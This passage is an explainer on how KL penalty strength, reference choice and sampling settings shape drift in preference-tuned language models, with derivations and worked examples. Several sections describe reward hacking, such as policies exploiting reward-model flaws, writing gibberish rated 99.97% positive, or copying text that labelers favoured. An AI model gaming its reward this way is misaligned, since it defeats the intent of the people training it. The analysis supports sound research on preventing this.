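# How the KL penalty and sampling settings affect drift in preference-tuned language models

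## What drift means and which settings affect it

Preference tuning trains a language model that has already learned to write to give answers that score better with people, with a statistical model of people's judgements, or with a program that checks them. It may also change the answers' length and tone, how much they vary when a question is repeated, and the model's skill at tasks outside the training set. *Drift* is the change, wanted or unwanted, in output distribution or behaviour between a tuned model and a specified model from which it started.

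Drift depends directly on the strength of a training penalty for diverging from a frozen earlier copy of the model, and on the rules for sampling text. The sampling rules affect training because, in most forms of preference tuning, the model learns from its own samples. They also matter in use because they determine which of the model's possible answers a reader sees. The penalty is designed to limit drift, unlike learning rate, training length and data, which also affect it.

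### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token answer has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it 18% of the time. A model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. This distribution is too large to list, but anyone with access to the model can compute the probability of a given response. In reinforcement learning, the model under training is called the *policy*, usually written π.

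Small changes in token probabilities compound because the probabilities multiply across an answer. If tuning raises the probability of each token in a 100-token answer from 0.80 to 0.82, the whole answer becomes about twelve times as likely.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained, or base, model continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes this order, with two further rounds of base training before SFT and with preference tuning and reinforcement learning after it. The order can vary, and the same report also describes reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model.

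In the oldest form of preference tuning, developers train a separate *reward model* to imitate human choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one, then fitted a reward model that gave the chosen continuation a high score relative to the others. The policy then generated responses, called *rollouts*, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy's weights, making high-scoring responses more probable. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for their style tasks, while the policy trained on two million rollouts. The reward model therefore scored far more text than the labelers had read, and most of it came from a policy that was moving away from the one whose samples they had judged.

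Because of that gap, researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises, from the *true reward*, the quality that the score stands for. They measure the true reward by asking people or, in simulations, with a second "gold" reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model or rollouts. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its loss compares how much the policy has raised each answer's probability relative to a frozen reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the rollouts but replaces the reward model with a program. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy generates rollouts, the program checks them, and the resulting rewards are used to update the policy. The program's check is still a proxy, since faulty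 reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. But in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert judges verifiable rewards much less prone than reward models to overoptimization, where further gains in the proxy lower the true reward.

### Measuring the distance with KL divergence

Training measures the policy's divergence from a frozen copy called the *reference model*. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this is typically a snapshot of the policy taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. The reference model needs no training, but it still has to process every rollout, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

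The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words, draw text from the policy, take the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that text, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the tuned policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then

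KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

Swap the two models, so that the average runs over text from the reference, and the answer changes:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 nats.

The difference is small here, but it can grow without limit. If the policy stops producing the second token entirely, so that its probabilities are 1 and 0, the policy-first figure rises only to 0.693 nats, while the reference-first figure becomes infinite. *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback, describes the asymmetry by what each direction penalizes. The policy-first direction, called *reverse KL*, heavily penalizes producing text that is improbable under the reference, while the reference-first direction, *forward KL*, penalizes failing to cover text that is likely under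 it. Nearly all training penalties use reverse KL, so a policy can stop giving half of its former answers and incur only a modest penalty.

Published drift figures do not all measure KL divergence in the same direction. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked forward KL divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96). Those divergence values are not directly comparable with a KL curve from a training log, which measures the reverse direction.

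Drift also depends on response length, because the divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected next-token divergences along it. A divergence of 0.193 nats at every position adds up to 19.3 nats over 100 tokens. In their positive-sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on 24-token continuations, an average of about 0.42 nats per token.

Drift is probably not spread evenly across tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model with two RLVR descendants, token by token, on answers to competition mathematics problems. One descendant was trained without a KL penalty, and its next-token distributions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions. For the other, the share was above 98%. The two training recipes also differed in how tightly they limited each update,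 so the gap does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A version of the base model trained with SFT instead of RLVR had changed at many more positions. Yet swapping a small fraction of an RLVR model's token choices back to the base model's was enough to return its accuracy to the base level. Average drift in nats per token can therefore be close to zero even when a few changed tokens determine the answer.

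The training objective is the average reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β is the *penalty strength*. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and β = 0 removes the penalty. The same kind of term can also be used outside reinforcement learning, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) does in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### What training produced and what decoding draws from it

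Training produces a model that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. A *decoding* rule then uses those probabilities to choose each token of the text a reader sees. One option is to sample from the model's probabilities unchanged, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Temperature* (T) is a number that divides the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, so it keeps more candidates when the probability is spread over many tokens and fewer when it is concentrated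 on a few.

Suppose a model has read "The soup was" and gives probabilities to five next words. The last column shows the divergence, in nats, of each resulting distribution from the unmodified one, averaged over the words that the rule draws.

| Rule | hot | good | cold | thin | blue | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (T = 1) | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
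| T = 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.123 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.167 |
| T = 2 | 0.340 | 0.215 | 0.186 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.211 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.051 |

The weights are the same in every row, but greedy decoding moves the output further from the model's own distribution than the two-token policy above moved from its reference. When a tuned model gives the same answer every time, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether training or a low temperature narrowed the distribution.

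Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how output depends on the decoding method by running GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the same weights and the same prompt, a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation by carrying several candidates forward, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced an incoherent passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed the second failure on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up fairly often, and proposed top-p sampling as the remedy. Tuned models in current use have much cleaner distributions than GPT-2, so these particular failures are dated, but output still depends on the decoding method.

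Truncation also makes drift harder to measure. If one model's top-p set contains a token that the other's excludes, the KL divergence in one direction is infinite. The Qwen Pilot Team therefore used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed 0.693 nats.

### Drift from which model?

"Base behaviour" can mean the behaviour of the pretrained model, the SFT model or an earlier release of the same product, so a drift figure can't be interpreted unless the baseline is stated. Developers of open models often publish the intermediate versions, so outsiders can use any of them as the baseline. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists these versions for the OLMo and Tülu families. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, they run from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR to the final release.

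Measured drift can depend heavily on which model is used as the starting point. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports results from a single recall test on four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49, and the final RLVR model 48. The final model therefore had 146 fewer failures than the base model, 10 fewer than the SFT model, and one fewer than the DPO model. Only the last two differences are relevant to preference tuning, and even those compare released versions without isolating the effect of each training objective.

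The reference model in the KL penalty may not be any of the baselines a user has in mind. Ziegler and colleagues describe theirs as the pretrained model, but they first fine-tuned it on a corpus of books for the style tasks, and for every task they divided its logits by a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5. This built a decoding setting into the reference, so even the original pretrained model, sampled at temperature 1, would have a positive KL divergence from it.

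Some recipes also replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the policy. The logged KL then restarts from zero at each replacement, while the distance from the original model may keep growing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, warns that this "changes what KL means" and recommends a fixed reference when the aim is to preserve the original model's abilities. Neither kind of reference is much help to an operator replacing last year's release with this year's, because the relevant baseline is last year's release and no training log records the divergence from it.

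### Drift that buys nothing

Preference tuning is meant to change the starting model, so some drift from it is intended. Drift is a problem when it does not increase the true reward, whether or not it increases the proxy reward.

The penalty came out of exactly this worry. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, published at a machine learning conference the following year, trained a small network on 30,000 songs and then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies obey rules of music theory. They knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. A comparison model that trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes that, by the original network's reckoning, were about as likely as random picks from the 38 options. (Lambert's lecture describes this work as being about dialogue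 agents; its experiments were on melodies and on drug-like molecules.)

Three years later, Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to pretrained language models and gave several reasons for using it. It preserves some randomness in the output and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the definition of success, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained against a sentiment classifier, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Rewarding randomness directly, without a penalty for departing from natural text, still produced gibberish.

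Their summarization models drifted in a way that is harder to judge than gibberish. The tuned model copied whole sentences from the source in 98% of cases on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts, and labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the labelers' preferences, the usual measure of true reward, were themselves partly a proxy. Copying did improve accuracy. In a small check by the researchers, 29 of the tuned model's 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a supervised model.

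A small divergence also does not guarantee good behaviour. A coding error in the same project flipped the sign of the reward but left the penalty's pull towards natural language intact. The penalty kept the resulting model's text fluent, but the model wrote sexually explicit material whatever the prompt, which labelers had instructions to rate lowest.

In current training runs, the warning sign is usually that metrics move in conflicting directions, so a run can look successful to anyone watching only the reward. *What Broke & Why* describes a typical case in which the task reward and the divergence from the reference model rise together while the score on a held-out test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300.

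## What a given penalty strength asks of the model

For any β above zero, exactly one policy maximises the training objective, and a short formula gives it. A real run only approximates that policy, because it trains for a limited number of steps on a sample of responses. The formula still shows how much drift comes from the reward and the penalty, apart from any that faulty optimisation adds.

### Deriving the optimal policy

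Write R(y) for the reward of response y. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Take −β outside both sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − R(y)/β }.

Since R(y)/β is the log of exp(R(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] }.

The denominator is now a positive weight for each response, but these weights do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each weight by Z to get a probability distribution:

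π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Putting Z · π*(y) back in place of the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so J is largest when π = π*. This optimal policy is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

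This proof is much older than language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a compact version of it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the divergence in the last line differs from the one in the penalty. The penalty measures distance from the reference, while training as a whole reduces the distance to π*. A run that starts at the reference has to move away from it to get closer to π*, so the logged KL rises somewhat in a correct run.

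### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is harmless but dull, and B is good. People dislike C, but it scores highest because of a flaw in the reward model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |

At β = 1 the weights are 0.70 · e⁰ = 0.700 for A, 0.29 · e¹ = 0.788 for B and 0.01 · e³ = 0.201 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.689, gives probabilities of 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119. The same steps give the other rows below.

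| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| β = 2 | 0.572 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| β = 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.86 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward peaks near β = 1.9 and then falls, so this is overoptimization even though every row is an exact optimum. When β is large, most of the probability that leaves A goes to B. But halving β squares every factor exp(R/β), so C's factor rises from 20 at β = 1 to 403 at β = 0.5, which outweighs its low starting probability.

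The most probable response changes abruptly as β falls. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derived the condition for two responses to tie under the optimal policy:

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

In the example, A and B tie at β = 1.13, and B and C tie at β = 0.59, so A is the most probable response above 1.13, B between the two values, and C below 0.59. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, one more probable under the reference model with a reward of 0.75, and one less probable with a reward of 1.0. According to the condition, the policy's preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

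### Why β does not carry over between reward scales

In the optimal policy, β appears only as a divisor of the reward, so multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that one can fold β into the reward.

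A value of β copied from another project can therefore be far too weak or far too strong. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range for preference tuning at 0.01 to 0.1. In the A/B/C example, β = 0.1 would give C more than 99.9999% of the probability. If the three rewards were instead 0, 0.1 and 0.3, β = 0.1 would reproduce the β = 1 row exactly. The quantity to compare across projects is the difference in reward between plausible responses to the same prompt, divided by β. This ratio also varies between prompts within one run, so a single β keeps the policy close to the reference model where the rewards are similar and lets it drift further where they are far apart.

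One way around the problem is to set a target divergence and let β adjust to meet it. Lambert describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used for their KL targets. It raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. In the example, a target of 0.30 nats leads to the β = 1 policy whatever units the reward is in, but the target doesn't keep C out of that policy.

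### Sampling from the tuned policy

The rewards in the table above are for responses sampled from the policy's own probabilities. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses squares each response's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the true reward of the β = 1 policy from 0.23 to 0.47 but lowers that of the β = 0.5 policy from −0.86 to −1.31.

| Average true reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
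|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.86 |
| Response-level temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | −1.31 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.23 | −0.86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.96 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Sharpening favours whichever response is already the most probable. At β = 1 the most probable response is B, so C's share drops from 12% to under 4%, and the divergence of the sampled text from the reference falls from 0.30 to 0.17 nats. At β = 0.5 the most probable response is C, so its share grows from 59% to 76%, and the divergence rises from 2.21 to 3.16 nats.

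Greedy choice, the extreme version, returns A at β = 2, as it would from the reference model, so someone comparing greedy outputs would find no drift. It also makes β = 1 look like the best of the three policies, whereas unmodified sampling makes β = 2 look best. With top-p sampling, a small change in the cutoff can matter. At β = 1, B and A together hold 88% of the probability, so a cutoff of 0.85 removes C and a cutoff of 0.9 keeps it. Testing at 0.85 would never reveal the exploit, but users sampling at 0.9 would see it about one time in eight.

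A real decoder can't apply temperature to whole responses in this way, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible response. Instead, it applies temperature to each token, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose an answer opens with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "No" (0.4). After "Yes" the model chooses between two equally likely explanations, and after "No" it always gives the same explanation. The three complete answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. A response-level temperature of 0.5 raises the "No" answer to 0.47. A token-level temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to 0.69 and 0.31 but leaves the two explanations equally likely, so the "No" answer falls to 0.31 and each "Yes" answer rises to 0.35.

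Response-level temperature always preserves the ranking of complete responses, as Slocum and colleagues point out, but token-level temperature can change it. In a real model, whether a lower temperature suppresses or promotes something like C depends partly on where in the text C branches off from the alternatives and on how many ways there are to finish each branch.

### The two parts of the penalty

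The KL divergence is the difference between two more familiar quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The policy's *entropy*, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The *cross-entropy*, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), is high when the policy produces text that is improbable under the reference. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so subtracting β times the divergence rewards variety and penalizes improbable text, both with weight β.

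In the example, the reference has an entropy of 0.65 nats, the β = 1 policy 0.97 and the β = 0.5 policy 0.91. Both tuned policies are more varied than the reference because it put most of its probability on A. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the entropy hardly changes, while the cross-entropy rises from 1.27 to 3.12 nats. A monitor that tracked only entropy would miss most of the difference between a policy that exploits the reward model occasionally and one that does so most of the time.

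Giving the two parts separate coefficients, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy, changes the optimal policy to

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(R(y)/α).

Setting α equal to β recovers the usual formula. Any other ratio has the same effect as sampling the usual optimum at a response-level temperature of α/β. A developer can therefore use training to set a response-level temperature, which a decoder can't apply directly.

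### Majority preferences

Slocum and colleagues use this split to counter the overweighting of majority opinion. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers y to y′ equal exp(R(y) − R(y′)). If 80% of raters prefer y, the odds are 4 to 1. When the reference gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy raises these odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 they become 4¹⁰ to 1, so the tuned model would give the minority's answer about once in a million attempts.

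The same arithmetic applies to weak preferences. If raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, that can make the tuned model drop the other. Slocum and colleagues also give a case where the loss of variety reduces accuracy. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one of two techniques, a tuned model may use it every time, even on problems that only the other can solve.

In the paper's formula, the exaggeration comes from a small β, although the paper attributes it to the KL penalty. At β = 1 the exponent is 1 and the raters' odds are unchanged, but the reference then has a strong influence. If the reference favours y′ by 10 to 1 and raters favour y by 4 to 1, the tuned model still favours y′ by 2.5 to 1. Two coefficients can preserve the raters' odds while weakening the reference, which a single coefficient cannot do. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference's 10 to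 1 shrinks to about 1.3 to 1, and the tuned model favours y by roughly 3 to 1.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, trains with α larger than β. They tested it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on human preferences, and compared it with DPO sampled at a range of token-level temperatures. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than temperature sampling alone in all nine pairings of these measures, and in six of nine once they also allowed top-k, top-p and min-p, a cutoff that scales with the probability of the most likely token. In one example, a two-sentence story from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code. Output from Soft Preference Learning stayed mostly readable even at a response-level temperature of 11,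 though its quality fell.

On mathematics problems, the benefit depended on difficulty. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and counted it as solved if any was correct. On the hardest grade-school problems, their method beat standard DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%, and it matched DPO's 128-answer result with 84 answers. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The higher-entropy models were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning the probabilities they gave to answers came closer to how often those answers were right.

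All the chat runs used β = 0.1, so the results do not show how much of the gain ordinary DPO would have achieved with a larger β. Raters also disagreed 37% of the time in the chat data, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this disagreement may be noise. Where disagreement is noise, overweighting the majority removes errors, as a majority vote would, while matching the raters' proportions would reproduce their mistakes.

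Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the penalty in the same way but mostly changed the entropy weight in the opposite direction. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy part by a coefficient α, defined relative to β, so α = 1 is standard DPO and a value below 1 makes the policy sharper. They reasoned that operators already lower the sampling temperature to improve accuracy, and that building the sharpening into the objective is better. With a 7-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, α = 0.9 raised the grade-school mathematics score from 26.4 to 28.8, and α = 0.95 raised a coding score from 28.8 to 30.7. The mathematics gain is close to the size of the variation between seeds, while the coding gain is well above it.

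The sharper models had lower entropy at temperature 1, but they lost less accuracy as the temperature rose. On a multiple-choice test, Omura and colleagues could therefore sample them at higher temperatures and get more varied output for the same score. For coding with more than 100 attempts per problem, a value above 1 worked better, which agrees with what Slocum and colleagues found on hard mathematics.

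Neither raising nor lowering the entropy coefficient is safe in general. In the A/B/C example at β = 1, halving it cuts C to under 4% and raises the true reward to 0.47, as in the temperature table. Doubling it raises C to 21% and lowers the true reward to about zero. Extra variety helps when the rare responses are good, but a flawed reward model's scores don't show which ones are.

### Does reverse KL cause the loss of diversity?

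Many researchers trace the narrowing of tuned models to the direction of the KL divergence. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the standard account. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking*: it penalizes dropped answers only slightly, so a policy can settle on one peak of the target distribution and drop the others. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forward KL grows without limit as the policy drops any part of the target, which makes it *mode-covering*. On this account, a forward-KL penalty should protect diversity.

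The textbook also gives an argument for reverse KL. SFT minimises forward KL towards its training examples, and the model may have to take probability away from older skills to cover them. Reinforcement learning can shift one part of the distribution towards high reward and leave the rest unchanged. The same property would then explain both a narrower range of answers to one prompt and better retention of earlier abilities.

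GX-Chen and colleagues object that the mode-seeking account comes from a setting that does not match language models. The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The curve cannot match both, so what it misses depends on the direction of the divergence. Omura and colleagues motivated H-DPO with such a fit. A language model, however, is flexible enough to represent a distribution with many peaks, so if training reaches the optimum, minimising the divergence in either direction reproduces the target. The result then depends on whether the target has many peaks, and GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common situations in which it does not.

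When β is small, even a slight difference in reward can make the optimal policy strongly favor one response. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value in common use, the optimal policy makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient has the same problem.

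In the other situation, the rewards are equal, as is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. The rewards then cancel, so at every β the optimal policy keeps the reference's probability ratio between any two correct answers. If a checker accepted both B and C, B would stay 29 times as probable as C no matter how far a developer lowered the penalty. *SAGE* (2026) attributes this effect to a flaw in reverse KL, which multiplies the reference's probabilities and so leaves rare correct solutions rare. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty also preserves the ratio, so switching to forward KL would not fix the problem.

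With unequal rewards, the direction does change the optimum. Under a forward-KL penalty it is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimum for this case and observes that the normalising term depends on the rewards. Applying the formula to the A/B/C example gives a mixed result. At β = 0.1, reverse KL leaves A, the reference's usual answer, with a probability of about 7 in a trillion, while forward KL leaves it with 2.3%. That is the protection that the mode-covering account predicts. At β = 1, however, forward KL gives C a share of 62%, against 12% under reverse KL. Forward KL averages over text from the reference, where C hardly ever appears, so it charges little for making C common. The two penalties are not equally strong at the same β, but the pattern survives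 an adjustment for that. With forward KL at β = 2.3, where the average proxy reward is about the same as with reverse KL at β = 1, C still gets 17%. Someone worried about exploits of the reward model has a reason to prefer reverse KL, even at some cost in variety.

The theory therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that β and the reward scale are important, but the choice of divergence still matters. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), posted on the project page, lists the type of regularizer among the things that define the target. Their argument is also about runs that reach the optimum. If a run stops early, the path the model takes during training still matters, and the mode-seeking account may describe that path better.

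*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every response some probability as long as the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees a probability above zero. A response with a probability of 7 in a trillion meets that condition, and in practice no user will ever see it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause in the other half of the objective. In an idealised model of training without a penalty, they show that the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

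p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same positive a, so the more common one gets the larger push, becomes more common still, and pulls further ahead. On this view the KL penalty does not cause the collapse and only holds it back. The push weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward then approaches that of a correct answer, so a run of ordinary length may stop well short of a single outcome.

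Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, this cut the distance from the intended distribution to about a ninth of what it was under GRPO, a common method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. In a four-dimensional grid, it cut the distance by less than a third.

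An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that both explanations apply. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each, at several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. But the optimal policy should keep the starting model's odds between the two numbers, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. A self-reinforcing push of the kind Sinha and colleagues describe, set off by chance early in training, could explain them.

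GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards so that the target has many peaks. It takes the high-reward response that is most probable under the reference as an anchor, then gives every other response above a reward threshold the score that makes it as probable as the anchor under the target. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a reverse-KL penalty, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14, against 3.96 for GRPO, each with an uncertainty of about 0.25, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly. With a forward-KL penalty, the average number of kinds rose to 4.62.

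The method depends on the reward accurately distinguishing good responses from bad ones. In the A/B/C example at β = 1 and a threshold of 1, both B and C qualify, and B is the anchor. C's reward rises from 3 to 4.37, its probability nearly triples to 35%, and the true reward falls from 0.23 to −0.35.

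## Estimating the divergence on sampled text

The A/B/C example had three possible responses, so a short sum gave each divergence exactly. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token responses, too many to sum over. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from rollouts. It takes the probability of each sampled token under the policy and the reference, and a formula called an estimator converts these probabilities into a figure in nats.

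Researchers often use the same estimator to monitor KL divergence and to compute the penalty that updates the model's weights. An estimator can be accurate enough for monitoring and still cause the penalty to update the weights in the wrong direction.

### Three estimators

For a text y sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

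k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first estimator is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. The table shows all three estimators for the two-token example, with a policy of (0.8, 0.2) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
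| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over many samples equals the true value, here 0.193. k1 and k3 are unbiased, while k2 averages 11% too low. The drawback of k1 is its scatter. It is negative for one token in five, although a KL divergence can never be negative. k3 reduces the scatter by adding r − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own text. k3 is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

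Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with about 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, the difference was much smaller (2 times for k1 and 1.7 for k3), and k2 had a bias of 25%. He concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

k3 can do much worse than k1 on language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to tune GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

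The error comes from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model almost never does. A negative review makes r enormous, but when the sample contains none, the average of r falls below 1 and the k3 estimate is too low. The gap of 0.48 nats between the two averages implies that r averaged about 0.52 in these samples, although Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability. They computed r for whole responses. Most training code applies k3 token by token, which keeps r less extreme, but the same problem can occur at any token to which the reference assigns a high probability and the policy a very low one.

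### Using more of the next-token distribution

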